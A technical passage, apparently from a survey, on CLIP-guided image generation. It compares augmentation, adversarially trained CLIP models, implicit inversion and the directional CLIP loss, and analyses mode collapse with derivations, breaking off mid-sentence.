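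*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that plain CLIP produced mainly noise when guiding free pixels without augmentations, but could yield meaningful images, with no further constraint, once the search optimised several augmented copies together. These images were still clearly worse than those from adversarially trained versions of CLIP. Differences in the augmentations and the number of steps may explain the disagreement with CLIPDraw. All three groups also judged mainly by eye, so they may have set different standards for a meaningful image.

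### Scenes built with CLIP alone

Three-dimensional scenes are a demanding test because there is often no trained generator to keep the images natural. Lee and Chang (2022), in *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, started from an empty block of small cells, each with a colour and a density. At every step they rendered the block from a random direction, made up to 64 altered copies of the picture and used CLIP to adjust the cells. They then switched the alterations on and off:

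- With none, the results were noisy and didn't fit the prompt.
- With only the colour changes, shifts and cutouts that FuseDream also uses, textures appeared, but the matter was scattered through space like a cloud of points.
- With only random backgrounds (checkerboards, textures or noise placed behind the object), the matter gathered into something like a solid object.
- With both, the objects matched their prompts more clearly.

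Random changes of perspective removed stray background texture from an image of an apple tree but made a plate of food look smooth and almost cartoonish. Crowson and colleagues had found that such changes helped the geometry of VQGAN's images, so the best set of alterations seems to depend on the generator and the prompt.

Augmentation can also leave gradients too small to guide the search. Lee and Chang normally added a term that encourages matter to form inside a central sphere. Without that term, augmentation left the scene blank, with gradients near zero. They suspect that augmentation makes the score more discontinuous. Liu and colleagues argue instead that averaging smooths it. A score that is smooth but almost flat around an empty scene would also explain the blank results.

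Lee and Chang also tested whether scenes matched their prompts when judged by a second CLIP model. For 153 prompts, they measured how often the guiding model and the second model each identified the prompt from a rendered view. With Dream Fields, an earlier method that uses random backgrounds, the guiding model was correct for 93.5% of scenes and the second model for 59.8%. With Lee and Chang's simplest block of cells and all the augmentations, the figures were 90.9% and 83.0%. Scenes made with more kinds of augmentation thus seem less tailored to the guiding model, but the two methods also represent and train their scenes differently, so augmentation may not explain the whole difference.

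### Using several CLIP models

Requiring two or three CLIP models to agree on an image has helped only modestly in practice, though it should rule out many fooling images because they often transfer poorly between models. Fort and Whitaker averaged the gradients of three models and describe the improvement as marginal. They also noticed that some CLIP models were particularly bad guides, for no obvious reason.

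When Lee and Chang used ViT-L/14, the largest CLIP model they tried, to guide the search alone, the scenes were noisy and incoherent. They suspect that fooling images are easier to find for larger models. But when they added ViT-L/14 after a smaller model had guided the first third of the run, many scenes had finer detail than either model produced alone, presumably because the smaller model had already fixed the overall shape. Images of pizza came out worse, perhaps because the two models steered the image towards different pizzas.

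### The cost

Every altered copy needs its own pass through CLIP, while the generator runs only once per step. CLIPDraw uses 8 copies per step, and Fort and Whitaker use 32. Lee and Chang use 64 copies per step for 15,000 steps, which adds up to 960,000 passes per scene. A scene takes about 35 minutes on a consumer graphics card with the smallest model. Adding ViT-L/14 to a mid-sized model raised the time from 66 to 114 minutes and memory use from 15 to 35 gigabytes.

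FuseDream takes about three minutes per image and spends more than half of that scoring the 10,000 starting codes. Crowson and colleagues measured 188 seconds per image for VQGAN+CLIP on a data-centre graphics card, against 16 for minDALL-E. But minDALL-E had first needed 792 hours of training on such cards, so for someone making a few images, the slow search still took less computing time once that training was counted.

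### What survives the averaging

Written words survive these constraints best. CLIPDraw wrote letters resembling "Yeti" into its picture of a yeti taking a selfie, and filled a drawing for "hashtag" with the word itself. Frans and colleagues countered this with a negative prompt, which lowers the loss as the image becomes less similar to an unwanted text. Penalising "words and text" at 0.3 times the weight of the main prompt replaced many of the words with faces. Fort and Whitaker do the same with the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". But many negative prompts had almost no effect, and Frans and colleagues found none that consistently improved the drawings.

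Errors of arrangement also survive. For "a dog near a boat", FuseDream produced a boat with a dog-like sail, and for "a butterfly near a boat" it left out the boat. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by generating a foreground and a background separately and pasting one into the other. An image of an elephant on a roof scored about as well on AugCLIP with an obvious seam as without one, so they needed a separate loss to remove the seam. In Lee and Chang's scenes, animals such as cats and zebras had the wrong geometry. A known failure of this kind is an object whose pattern repeats on several sides. Each view can score well with CLIP even though the whole object is impossible, and altering a single view would not reveal the error.

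### Attacking the average directly

Researchers had already tried random alterations as a defence for image classifiers, where an attacker may change each pixel only slightly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets out the standard attack on such defences, called expectation over transformation. It relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

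∇ₓ E_a [ f( a(x) ) ] = E_a [ ∇ₓ f( a(x) ) ]

where f is the output under attack. The attacker samples some alterations, averages their gradients and takes a step. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), ten samples per step were enough to remove nearly all the protection. Random compression and blurring still helped slightly, while random colour changes and conversion to grey didn't help at all. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that a defence with a much larger set of alterations had also looked stronger than it was, because earlier attacks had used only approximate gradients.

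If f is the CLIP score, every optimiser that raises AugCLIP is carrying out this attack on the averaged score, and the failures on free pixels show that the attack can succeed. The fast gradient sign method is a much weaker test than a long search of this kind, so AugCLIP's resistance to it is weak evidence that AugCLIP would resist a determined attacker.

Augmentation can help guidance even though it fails as a security measure. An attacker needs only one misleading image within a small distance of the original, and averaging the score over augmentations rarely removes them all. In guidance, the image can change by any amount, and the result depends on which kind of change raises the score fastest. Averaging reduces how much faint speckle raises the score, so guidance more often produces visible structure.

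*NatADiff* (2025) supports this account. It uses a diffusion model to generate images that an image classifier mislabels, and tests this attack with and without augmenting the classifier's input. Augmentation hardly changed how often the images fooled the classifier that had guided them, but images made with augmentation fooled other classifiers significantly more often and looked more like natural photographs that classifiers get wrong. Averaging over augmentations had replaced patterns specific to one network with misleading features that many networks share.

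## Does a more robust CLIP give better guidance?

Augmentation and restricted image formats limit what the optimiser can exploit, but they leave CLIP just as vulnerable. Another approach is to retrain CLIP's image encoder so that small changes to a picture affect its score less. A CLIP retrained this way gives better guidance and can produce recognisable pictures without a generator. But retraining isn't strictly necessary. In 2026, an unmodified CLIP also produced coherent pictures when the search used a suitable image representation, although they were less realistic than those from the best retrained models.

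### Training on the worst small change

The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training. For each training picture, the procedure looks for the small change that does the most harm, then adjusts the network to withstand it. In CLIPAG (2023), Ganz and Elad extended this from image classifiers to pairs of images and captions:

min_θ Σ_(x,t) max_{‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε} [ 1 − cos( f_θ(x + δ), g(t) ) ]

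Here f_θ is the image encoder with weights θ, g is the text encoder, and the sum runs over training images x with their captions t. The inner maximum finds the change δ, of length at most ε, that most weakens the match between image and caption. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that even the changed image matches its caption. The formula omits the mismatched captions in each batch, which training also uses, as CLIP's original training did. Without them, the encoder could do fairly well by giving every image the same average embedding.

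Ganz and Elad set ε to 1.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 colour values, moves each by about 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. They chose a small limit because they wanted useful gradients rather than security, and because heavy retraining on their eight graphics cards could have erased much of what CLIP had learned on hundreds. They also froze the text encoder, which saved computing time and gave the image encoder a fixed target. They trained on four public collections of captioned images and searched for each harmful change in five gradient steps.

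### Why the gradient starts to resemble the prompt

A first-order approximation shows what this training does to the gradient. The most harmful small change is a step of length ε directly against the gradient of the CLIP score s, so the inner maximum is roughly

1 − s(x, t) + ε ‖∇ₓ s(x, t)‖₂

Training therefore penalises the length of the gradient. A faint speckle that can change the score a lot adds to this penalty, so training reduces its influence if it does little to help tell captions apart. Features such as ears and wheels remain influential because they are necessary for matching images to captions and no small change can add or remove them.

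Researchers call the result perceptually aligned gradients, and first noticed it in image classifiers. When they changed a picture step by step to raise a robust classifier's score for another category, the picture gained visible features of that category, whereas with an ordinary classifier it gained only noise. Networks made robust by averaging over random noise show the same property, so it does not depend on adversarial training. The approximation above explains why the meaningless part of the gradient shrinks, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest will make sense to a person.

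Ganz and Elad checked this for CLIP by plotting gradients for photographs and cartoons. Averaging over noise made plain CLIP's gradients somewhat more meaningful, but CLIPAG's gradients looked even more like what the captions described.

### CLIPAG in existing systems

CLIPAG has the same inputs and outputs as the CLIP model it replaces, so Ganz and Elad could swap it into existing systems without other changes. Their most informative test was the CLIPDraw comparison, in which two other CLIP models try to pick the right prompt out of 100 for each drawing. The table sets the results with CLIPAG as the guide beside those with plain CLIP:

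| Guide | Augmentation | ViT-H/14 | ConvNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | No | 1% | 2% |
| CLIPAG | No | 32% | 19% |
| Plain CLIP | Yes | 70% | 31% |
| CLIPAG | Yes | 72% | 52% |

Without augmentation, CLIPAG turned nearly unrecognisable drawings into ones the judges could sometimes identify. But augmentation alone helped more than robustness alone. Using both gave a clear gain only with ConvNext, the judge whose design differs more from the guide's. This fits the idea that CLIPAG's drawings depend less on quirks shared by similar networks, though 100 prompts are too few to be sure.

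CLIPAG's drawings also scored higher with an automatic judge of visual appeal, for 78% of prompts without augmentation and 66% with it. That judge was a CLIP model trained further on human ratings. The comparison may also favour CLIPAG because it started from a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, and both caption judges were trained on LAION images too, whereas CLIPDraw's original code uses OpenAI's CLIP.

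The gain was much smaller when a generator already constrained the image. With VQGAN+CLIP and 100 captions from MS COCO, the average CLIP score under ViT-H/14 (cosine similarity × 100) rose from 33.4 to 34.3. Ganz and Elad also tried CLIPStyler, which repaints a photograph in a style named by the user. It normally trains a small network for each photograph to keep the result coherent. In their example pictures, plain CLIP failed completely without that network, while CLIPAG still gave a reasonable result.

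None of these tests adapted a generator such as StyleGAN to a new text prompt, so they don't show whether CLIPAG would stop the pixel-level fooling that Gal and colleagues found under the global CLIP loss.

### Pictures without a generator

Ganz and Elad then removed the generator altogether and let CLIPAG change the pixels directly:

1. Draw blurry random pictures from a simple statistical model of 16-by-16-pixel photographs, enlarge them, and keep the one that best matches the prompt.
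2. Make randomly altered copies of the picture.
3. Compute the gradient of CLIPAG's score, averaged over the copies, and adjust the pixels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 1,000 rounds.

CLIPAG starts from pictures that are mostly coloured blobs, though it also gave meaningful results from pure noise. On 30,000 MS COCO captions, its images had an FID of 42.3 and an Inception Score of 18.7. Two methods from 2021 had already reached a lower FID. DALL-E, which has 12 billion parameters to CLIPAG's 150 million, had an FID of 27.5 and an Inception Score of 17.9. FuseDream, which uses plain CLIP with a frozen BigGAN, had an FID of 21.2 and an Inception Score of 34.3. A good generator therefore improved realism more than a robust CLIP did.

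CLIPAG's pictures were often colourful and cartoonish, which Ganz and Elad think raised the FID. As with ordinary CLIP, some pictures also contained attempts at words from their captions, such as "fiesta", "town" and "tower". Adversarial training makes the score resist faint changes to an image, but not changes as visible as large letters.

### Teaching CLIP to reject bad pictures

Adversarial training teaches CLIP to keep giving a good picture a high score after a small change. It does not directly teach CLIP to give a bad picture a low score, although guidance depends on this as well. Ganz and Elad (2024), in *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, added the missing half. Their model, CLIP-JEM, treats the CLIP score as a statement about probability:

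p(x, t) = exp( s(x, t) ) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity −s(x, t) is called the energy, and pairs with low energy are likely. If real pictures paired with their captions had the lowest energy, raising the score would also lead towards realistic pictures. Plain CLIP lacks this property because its training didn't include the kind of image an optimiser produces.

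CLIP-JEM therefore makes such images during training. For each caption, the procedure starts from random static and raises the current model's score for 50 steps. The resulting image x̃ then joins the training batch as a wrong answer. For caption k, the loss is

−log [ exp(s(x_k, t_k) / τ) / ( Σ_j exp(s(x_j, t_k) / τ) + Σ_j exp(s(x̃_j, t_k) / τ) ) ]

where τ is the scaling constant from CLIP's own training. The loss falls when the real photograph beats both the other photographs and the images that the optimiser has just made. The full objective adds one tenth of this loss to a contrastive adversarial loss of the kind CLIPAG uses. Training took 20,000 steps with the text encoder frozen, or ten days on eight graphics cards for the largest model.

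Both losses seem necessary. Ganz and Elad briefly trained one model with each loss and one with both, then compared the models' images for 16 captions. The energy loss alone gave meaningless images, the adversarial loss alone gave meaningful but unrealistic ones, and the combination looked best. This may help explain why Freiberger and colleagues had little success when they trained CLIP to reject fooling images. They added new fooling images to every batch, as CLIP-JEM does, but did not use adversarial training on real photographs.

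To generate a picture, CLIP-JEM starts from random pixels and takes 50 steps without augmentation, which lasts between one and five seconds. Ganz and Elad compared it with a version of CLIPAG that they trained on the same data, again using 30,000 MS COCO captions:

| Model | Augmentation | FID | CLIP score × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG, ConvNext-Large | No | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIPAG, ConvNext-Large | Yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
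| CLIP-JEM, ConvNext-Large | No | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNext-XXL | No | 23.4 | 33.5 |
| CLIP-JEM, ViT-B/32 | No | 68.3 | 34.5 |

CLIPAG still depended heavily on augmentation, while CLIP-JEM produced more realistic images without it. With CLIP-JEM, a ConvNext about the same size as the ViT-B/32 had a better FID, 34.8. Ganz and Elad attribute part of the difference to grid-like marks that the ViT leaves because it divides the image into patches. The ViT-B/32 version had the highest CLIP score in the table but one of the worst FIDs, so CLIP score was a poor guide to realism even among robust models.

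The T2I-CompBench benchmark measures whether a generator gives several objects the right attributes and relations. The largest CLIP-JEM averaged 0.400 across its six categories, against 0.368 for Stable Diffusion 2, a diffusion model from 2022. Attend-and-Excite, a method that adjusts Stable Diffusion 2 during sampling, averaged 0.414. CLIP-JEM was strong at matching colours, shapes and textures to objects, but it scored 0.084 on spatial relations such as "left of", against 0.134 for Stable Diffusion 2. Ganz and Elad attribute this weakness to CLIP.

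CLIP-JEM can also steer a diffusion model that had no text input in training. At each of 25 sampling steps, the diffusion model estimates the finished picture x̂₀ from the current noisy one, and CLIP-JEM shifts the estimate:

x̂₀ ← x̂₀ + η ∇ s(x̂₀, t)

where η sets the strength. Because CLIP-JEM sees only the estimate of the clean picture, it needs no special training on noisy images, unlike the CLIP models in GLIDE. The evidence consists of example pictures, so it is unclear how often this works.

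As a measure of image quality, CLIP-JEM was much harder to manipulate than plain CLIP. Ganz and Elad took pictures edited to match a text, the unedited originals and pure noise, then changed each colour value by at most 2/255 to lower the score of the good edits and raise the others:

| Picture | CLIP before | CLIP after | CLIP-JEM before | CLIP-JEM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited to match the text | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
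| Unedited | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

After the attack, plain CLIP ranked noise above a correct edit. CLIP-JEM kept the right order, although its margin between the edited and unedited pictures shrank by more than half.

Despite its robustness, CLIP-JEM produced very similar pictures for the same prompt from different random starts. Ganz and Elad kept the noise low during optimisation for stability, and suggest that more noise or different starting images might increase variety.

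### Leaving CLIP unchanged

D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Inversion Turns CLIP into a Decoder*, took the opposite approach and changed only the way the search represents the picture. Instead of a grid of pixels, they used an implicit neural representation, a small network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour:

F_ω(i, j) = (red, green, blue)

Changing the network's weights ω changes the picture. D'Orazio and colleagues chose a network whose early layers mainly control broad shapes and whose later layers control fine detail. The method has four parts:

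1. **A robust start.** The method finds a photograph whose caption resembles the prompt, blurs it, and trains the small network to reproduce it. This training also uses a minimum over a maximum, but the harmful changes apply to the network's own weights: min_ω max_Δ L( F_{ω+Δ}, blurred photograph ), with Δ limited to about 1% of the size of ω. The early steps of the search are then less likely to wreck the picture.
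2. **A better target.** Text and image embeddings occupy separate regions, so the method rotates the prompt's embedding towards the images. It computes the rotation from the 256 most similar captions and their photographs.
3. **Coarse to fine.** Over 400 steps, the highest learning rate moves from the early layers to the later ones, so broad shapes settle before detail appears. The method averages CLIP's embeddings over 32 altered copies at each step.
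4. **A pull towards photographs.** An extra loss keeps the picture's embedding near those of a few real photographs that suit the prompt.

"Robust" here refers only to the small image network. CLIP remains as fragile as before, but the search is less likely to exploit its weaknesses. D'Orazio and colleagues used 10,000 MS COCO captions to compare their method with two others that use an unmodified CLIP: Fort and Whitaker's multi-resolution search and the direct pixel search from *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024).

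| Search with unmodified CLIP | FID | CLIP score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct pixel search | 140.1 | 61.4 |
| Fort and Whitaker, one CLIP model | 161.8 | 22.7 |
| Fort and Whitaker, three CLIP models | 121.6 | 36.9 |
| Implicit inversion, random start, no photographs | 92.7 | 46.9 |
| Implicit inversion, full method | 72.5 | 38.6 |

Even without the robust start, the rotated target or the photographs, the method gave more realistic images than the older searches. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from representing the picture as a network and refining it from coarse to fine. In a separate test on 1,000 captions, dropping the coarse-to-fine schedule worsened the FID from 107.1 to 185.1, more than any other change did, and stripes appeared in the pictures almost at once.

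Dropping the robust start raised the FID to 121.0 but also raised the CLIP score from 38.8 to 43.0. D'Orazio and colleagues found that removing the rotated target or the pull towards photographs also raised both. These parts work by limiting how far the search optimizes the CLIP score. The direct pixel search is the extreme case, with by far the highest CLIP score and very unrealistic pictures.

So CLIP doesn't have to be robust to guide a search towards a coherent picture. Fort and Whitaker had argued that ordinary CLIP contains more knowledge of how things look than you would expect from its noisy gradients, and implicit inversion gives this view firmer support. But the fine-tuned models made more realistic images, with FIDs of 42.3 for CLIPAG and 23.4 for the largest CLIP-JEM. The true gap with CLIPAG may be somewhat smaller, since FID tends to be higher on smaller samples and the fine-tuned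 models were tested on 30,000 captions, more than implicit inversion was. The largest CLIP-JEM also uses a much bigger network than the ViT-B/32 in implicit inversion.

The two approaches can work together. D'Orazio and colleagues also ran their search with CLIPAG and CLIP-JEM instead of plain CLIP, but they show only examples, so the size of any extra benefit is unknown. An unmodified CLIP makes sense when retraining is too expensive or when the user wants to learn what CLIP itself associates with a text. A robust CLIP makes more sense when the search can't use such a restricted representation, for example because it must change the weights of an existing generator.

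### What robustness costs

A robust CLIP is usually worse at recognising ordinary photographs. Subtle textures can help distinguish similar things, but small changes to an image can alter them, so adversarial training teaches the network to rely on them less. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (Kim and Um, 2026) reports the accuracy of six adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP on five image collections. Plain CLIP classified 67.1% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the fine-tuned versions between 47.8% and 59.1%. Under attack, plain CLIP classified 0.2% correctly, and the fine-tuned versions between 3.4% and 15.1%.

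The loss of accuracy was worst on a dataset that tests whether a model can identify which of 211 countries or territories a photograph was taken in. Plain CLIP was right 15.3% of the time, and the weakest fine-tuned version 3.3%. A model that has lost this knowledge presumably can't guide an image towards the look of a particular country either. The version that lost the least accuracy also gained the least robustness, which suggests a trade-off between the two.

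These figures don't apply directly to CLIPAG or CLIP-JEM, which were trained on different data and with different limits on the perturbations. Ganz and Elad kept CLIPAG's perturbations small partly to avoid this kind of damage, but they judged both models by their images and scores and did not report classification accuracy. It is also unclear whether robustness itself causes the cartoonish look of CLIPAG's images. CLIP-JEM also used adversarial training but produced far more realistic images, so much of the problem was probably that CLIPAG did not penalise unrealistic ones.

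### Defences tested only on classifiers

Several defences from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid this cost by leaving CLIP's weights alone and correcting each picture, or its embedding, at the moment of use. Many build on the test-time counterattack, which applies a small change of its own to a suspicious picture:

δ = argmax_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ‖ f(x + δ) − f(x) ‖

A counterattack pushes the picture's embedding away from the wrong place where an attack has moved it, which may bring it back towards the right one. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds random sideways steps so that the counterattack explores more directions. Kim and Um's method, MAC, counterattacks several altered copies of the picture, pushing harder on copies that seem badly corrupted. *AGC* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses no gradients. It averages the embeddings of 32 copies with random changes of perspective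 and moves the original embedding towards that average, or past it.

All three papers tested their defences only on classification, where CLIP picks a label for a given picture, so it is unknown whether the defences help with generation. The classification results give reasons for caution. As with AugCLIP, an optimiser that raises the defended score acts like an attacker who knows about the defence. MAC classified 47.4% of pictures correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, but only 17.5% when Kim and Um designed the attack to target MAC.

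AGC's results are harder to interpret because it did better on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones, which a defence that only undid the damage should not do. With ViT-B/32, it classified 82.9% of attacked pictures correctly but only 56.7% of unaltered ones. On satellite photographs, the figures were 93.4% and 30.0%. A likely explanation is that the attack uses the correct label to decide which way to push the picture, so AGC can recover information about the label by pushing the other way. Li and colleagues also appear to have aimed their attacks at CLIP without AGC.

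CLIP-guided generation starts from noise or from another picture and optimises towards the prompt, so there is no correct label to leak. AGC's correction would then mostly give altered copies of the picture more weight than the original, which is close to what CLIPDraw and AugCLIP already do by averaging over such copies.

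## Why do generators collapse, and how does the directional loss oppose it?

A generator trained with the global CLIP loss tends to collapse because repeating the best-scoring image gives the lowest possible loss. A more robust CLIP doesn't change this, since it also scores each image separately. The directional CLIP loss instead compares each new image with the source image made from the same latent code. This opposes collapse because one repeated image can't differ from many different source images in the same way. Gal and colleagues support this loss mostly with pictures, and they measure the performance of *StyleGAN-NADA* as a whole.

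### Why one image is enough for the global loss

For a target text t, let ℓ(x) = D(x, t) be the loss of a single image x, where D is one minus the CLIP score. Training with the global CLIP loss minimises the average of ℓ over random latent codes w:

L_global(G) = E_w [ ℓ( G(w) ) ]

Let x* be the image with the lowest loss of all. One exists, because colour values have a limited range and CLIP's output varies continuously with them. The proof then takes three steps:

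1. No image has a lower loss than x*, so ℓ(G(w)) ≥ ℓ(x*) for every code w.
2. An average can't be lower than a bound that holds for every value in it, so L_global(G) ≥ ℓ(x*) for every generator G.
3. A generator that outputs x* for every code has L_global(G) = ℓ(x*), so it reaches the bound.

Suppose the best picture of a cat has a CLIP score of 0.30, and a generator that produces varied cats averages 0.27. A generator that only repeats the best picture has a loss of 0.70, while the varied generator has a loss of 0.73. If several pictures tie for the best score, a generator that produces all of them has the same loss as one that repeats a single picture.

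The proof concerns the lowest value of the loss, and training may stop well before reaching it. The generator's design may also prevent it from producing x* exactly. But nothing in the global loss pushes similar images apart, because the loss averages one term per image and no term depends on the other images.

The same reasoning applies to any fixed score computed on each image separately. With AugCLIP or a robust CLIP, some image still scores best, and a generator can repeat it. These defences may make the repeated image a better picture of a cat, but they don't reward the generator for making different cats.

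*Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) proves the equivalent result for a GAN with a fixed discriminator, where the best generator maps every latent code to an image that the discriminator rates as most likely to be real. In normal GAN training, however, the discriminator keeps learning, so if the generator repeats one image, the discriminator learns to reject it and the generator has to produce something else. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, illustrates this with a toy example in which the generator cycles from one kind of output to the next without ever covering them all at once. According to the tutorial, complete collapse is rare in GANs, but partial collapse, such as many images of the same dog from different angles, is common. CLIP's weights don't change while it guides a generator, so a repeated image keeps its high score.

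The proof also connects collapse with fooling. Unnatural images can outscore real photographs by a wide margin, so x* is probably an adversarial solution rather than a good picture of a cat. Whether the generator gets close to x* depends on how far training can change its weights.

### How the directional loss works

In StyleGAN, a mapping network turns random numbers into a latent code w, and a synthesis network turns the code into an image. The source generator G_s and the adapted generator G_a share one frozen mapping network, and training changes only G_a's synthesis network, which has about 24 million weights (Alanov, Titov and Vetrov, 2022, *HyperDomainNet*). Every latent code therefore gives a pair of images, for example a dog from the source generator and the adapted generator's version of that dog.

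The loss compares two differences in CLIP's space. With f as the image encoder and g as the text encoder, the text offset is

ΔT = g(target text) − g(source text)

and the image offset for a code w is

ΔI(w) = f( G_a(w) ) − f( G_s(w) )

For a change from dogs to cats, the two texts can simply be "Dog" and "Cat". The directional CLIP loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two offsets, averaged over latent codes:

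L_dir = E_w [ 1 − ( ΔI(w) · ΔT ) / ( ‖ΔI(w)‖ ‖ΔT‖ ) ]

The directional loss is 0 when every image changes exactly in the direction of the text offset, 1 when the changes are at right angles to it, and 2 when they go in the opposite direction.

The idea comes from an editing method in *StyleCLIP*. Patashnik and colleagues pointed out that image and text embeddings don't correspond one to one, because one sentence can describe many different pictures. They still expected the same change of meaning, such as from "a car" to "a sports car", to move both embeddings in roughly the same direction. The difference between the two directions is called offset misalignment.

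The formula ignores the length of the image offset. A slight change in the right direction has the same loss as a complete one, so the loss doesn't determine how far the adaptation should go. When Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) restyled three-dimensional scenes in *NeRF-Art*, the directional loss alone often left the new style too weak, so they added another loss to strengthen it. Gal and colleagues control the strength mainly through the length of training. They suggest running more steps than necessary, looking at the intermediate results and keeping the best.

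The formula is also undefined at the start, when the two generators are identical and the image offset is zero. Any implementation needs a tiny difference between the two images before it can compute a direction.

### Why one repeated image no longer fits

Gal and colleagues argue that collapse raises the directional loss. If the adapted generator makes only one image, the offsets from the various source images to that image point in different directions, so they can't all be parallel to the text offset.

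A short derivation shows how strict this condition is. Write u(w) for the embedding of the source image and v for the embedding of the repeated image. For the loss to be exactly zero, every image offset must be a positive multiple of the text offset:

v − u(w) = c(w) ΔT, with c(w) > 0

Rearranging gives

u(w) = v − c(w) ΔT

Only the number c(w) on the right-hand side depends on w, so all the source embeddings must lie on the line through v parallel to the text offset. A generator of varied dogs won't meet this condition, since its embeddings also differ by breed, pose, background and much else.

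The condition is even harder to meet because CLIP's embeddings all have length 1 and so lie on a sphere, which a line crosses at no more than two points. One of these points is v, and no source image can have that embedding because its offset would then be zero. That leaves at most one point for all the source images, so one repeated output can satisfy the loss exactly only if CLIP already gives every source image the same embedding.

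The sphere also determines what a perfect solution looks like. Let d be the text offset scaled to length 1. For a source embedding u, the only other point of the sphere on the line through u parallel to d is

v = u − 2 (u · d) d

This is the reflection of u across the plane through the sphere's centre perpendicular to d. It is a valid solution if the source image matches the source text better than the target text, as a picture of a dog should for "Dog" and "Cat". The reflection reverses the difference between the two scores, so if the original image scored 0.05 higher with "Dog" than with "Cat", the new image scores 0.05 higher with "Cat". Reflection also preserves the distances between embeddings, so the new embeddings are exactly as varied as the old ones.

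A real generator is unlikely to find images with precisely these embeddings, so what matters in practice is how much the loss rises when variety falls. Suppose the source embeddings lie at a distance r from the ideal line and the repeated image is a distance a further along it. The loss is then

1 − a / √(a² + r²)

The loss is about 0.29 when r equals a, and only 0.11 when r is half of a. The penalty is therefore small when the source images resemble one another and the text calls for a large change. The penalty is even smaller when the generator loses only part of its variety. Alanov and colleagues later found that diversity began to fall after several hundred training steps.

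The loss also doesn't protect variety that the text offset removes. When Gal and colleagues adapted a face generator to "doctor", it produced mostly men, and when they adapted it to "nurse", it produced mostly women. CLIP associates each word with one sex, so the direction used in the loss includes a change of sex. In their example, the problem disappeared when they replaced the text offset with an image offset, computed by subtracting the average embedding of the source generator's images from that of a few photographs of doctors or nurses.

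### Why fooling CLIP should become harder

Gal and colleagues also argue that, under the directional loss, the generator can fool CLIP only by finding adversarial changes that work on an endless supply of different images. Kim, Kwon and Ye (2021) repeat this argument in *DiffusionCLIP* and add that the necessary perturbation differs from image to image.

Training with either loss draws new latent codes at every step, so the number of images alone doesn't explain the difference between the two losses. The generator can lower the global loss by making the same fooling image for every code, but the directional loss penalizes this. The argument that the directional loss resists fooling therefore depends partly on the argument that it resists collapse.

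It also isn't a proof. The directional loss depends on the images only through their embeddings, so it can't distinguish turning a dog into a cat from adding a faint pattern that moves the dog's embedding in the same direction. If one pattern had this effect on most dogs, the generator could add it to every picture and get a low loss without losing any variety, but the pictures would still show dogs.

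The gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings is another reason to expect the directional loss to produce fewer images that fool CLIP. Under the global loss, an image can improve its score by moving across the gap towards the texts, regardless of what it shows. The text offset is the difference between two text embeddings, so it doesn't include the shift from images to texts. Chowers and colleagues observed that text embeddings vary little along the direction of the gap, which suggests that the text offset is nearly at right angles to it. Moving an image across the gap would then turn the image's offset away from the text offset and raise the directional loss. This prevents one way of getting a high score that works under the global loss, but a misleading pattern can still move an embedding within the image region.

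### Training only the relevant layers

The directional loss worked quickly for changes of texture. Turning photographs into a new style typically took 300 training steps of two images each, or about three minutes on a data-centre graphics card, and sketches sometimes needed only 50 steps. This training ended before the generator collapsed or overfitted. Larger changes of shape needed more steps, about 2,000 for a new animal, and the longer training made the generator unstable.

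Gal and colleagues therefore limited how much of the generator could change at each step. Different layers of StyleGAN control different aspects of an image, so a given change should need only some of them. Normally every layer receives the same latent code, but StyleGAN also accepts a separate code for each layer. Adaptive layer-freezing uses this to find the relevant layers, and repeats two phases throughout training:

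1. **Choosing the layers.** The method draws eight latent codes and gives each layer its own copy. With all weights frozen, it adjusts the copies by one optimisation step to lower the global CLIP loss. It then selects the k layers whose copies changed most.
2. **Training them.** The method unfreezes the selected layers and takes one training step with the directional CLIP loss. All other layers stay as they are.

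The number of layers selected, k, depends on the type of change. For textures, all 18 layers of the face generator could change, which in effect turns the selection off. Smaller changes of shape, such as from a human to a werewolf, used 12 layers, and changes from one animal to another used three. In every case, these parts stayed frozen: the mapping network, the small transformations that pass the latent code to each layer, and the layers that convert internal features into colours.

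The global loss is much less dangerous in the first phase than as a training objective. A generator collapses when its weights change so that different codes give the same image, and in this phase the weights stay fixed. The optimisation step adjusts only eight sets of codes, which the method uses only to rank the layers. Even if all eight moved towards the same cat, this would affect only which layers train next.

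Freezing the weights also makes fooling CLIP less likely, as it does in any search through latent codes. Gal and colleagues contrast this with the simpler approach of selecting the layers whose weights have the largest gradients, which may be the layers where a misleading pattern is easiest to add. The protection is incomplete because the first phase uses the adapted generator in its current state. If that generator already makes unrealistic images, searching its latent codes is less likely to lead back to realistic ones.

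Layer-freezing limits which layers can change at each step. But as Alanov and colleagues point out, the selection can differ from one step to the next, so in principle every layer can still change during training.

### Finishing the change from dog to cat

Some changes of shape remained incomplete. A generator adapted from dogs to cats produced cats, dogs and animals in between. One possible reason is that the directional loss doesn't require a change of any particular size, so an animal halfway to a cat can have a low loss.

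Gal and colleagues dealt with this by adding a latent mapper, the small network that *StyleCLIP* trains for each prompt to make edits faster. Once the adapted generator can make good cats from some codes, the mapper learns to move the other codes towards them. It computes a step M(w) for each code, and the generator then makes its image from w + M(w). With the generator frozen, the mapper trains on

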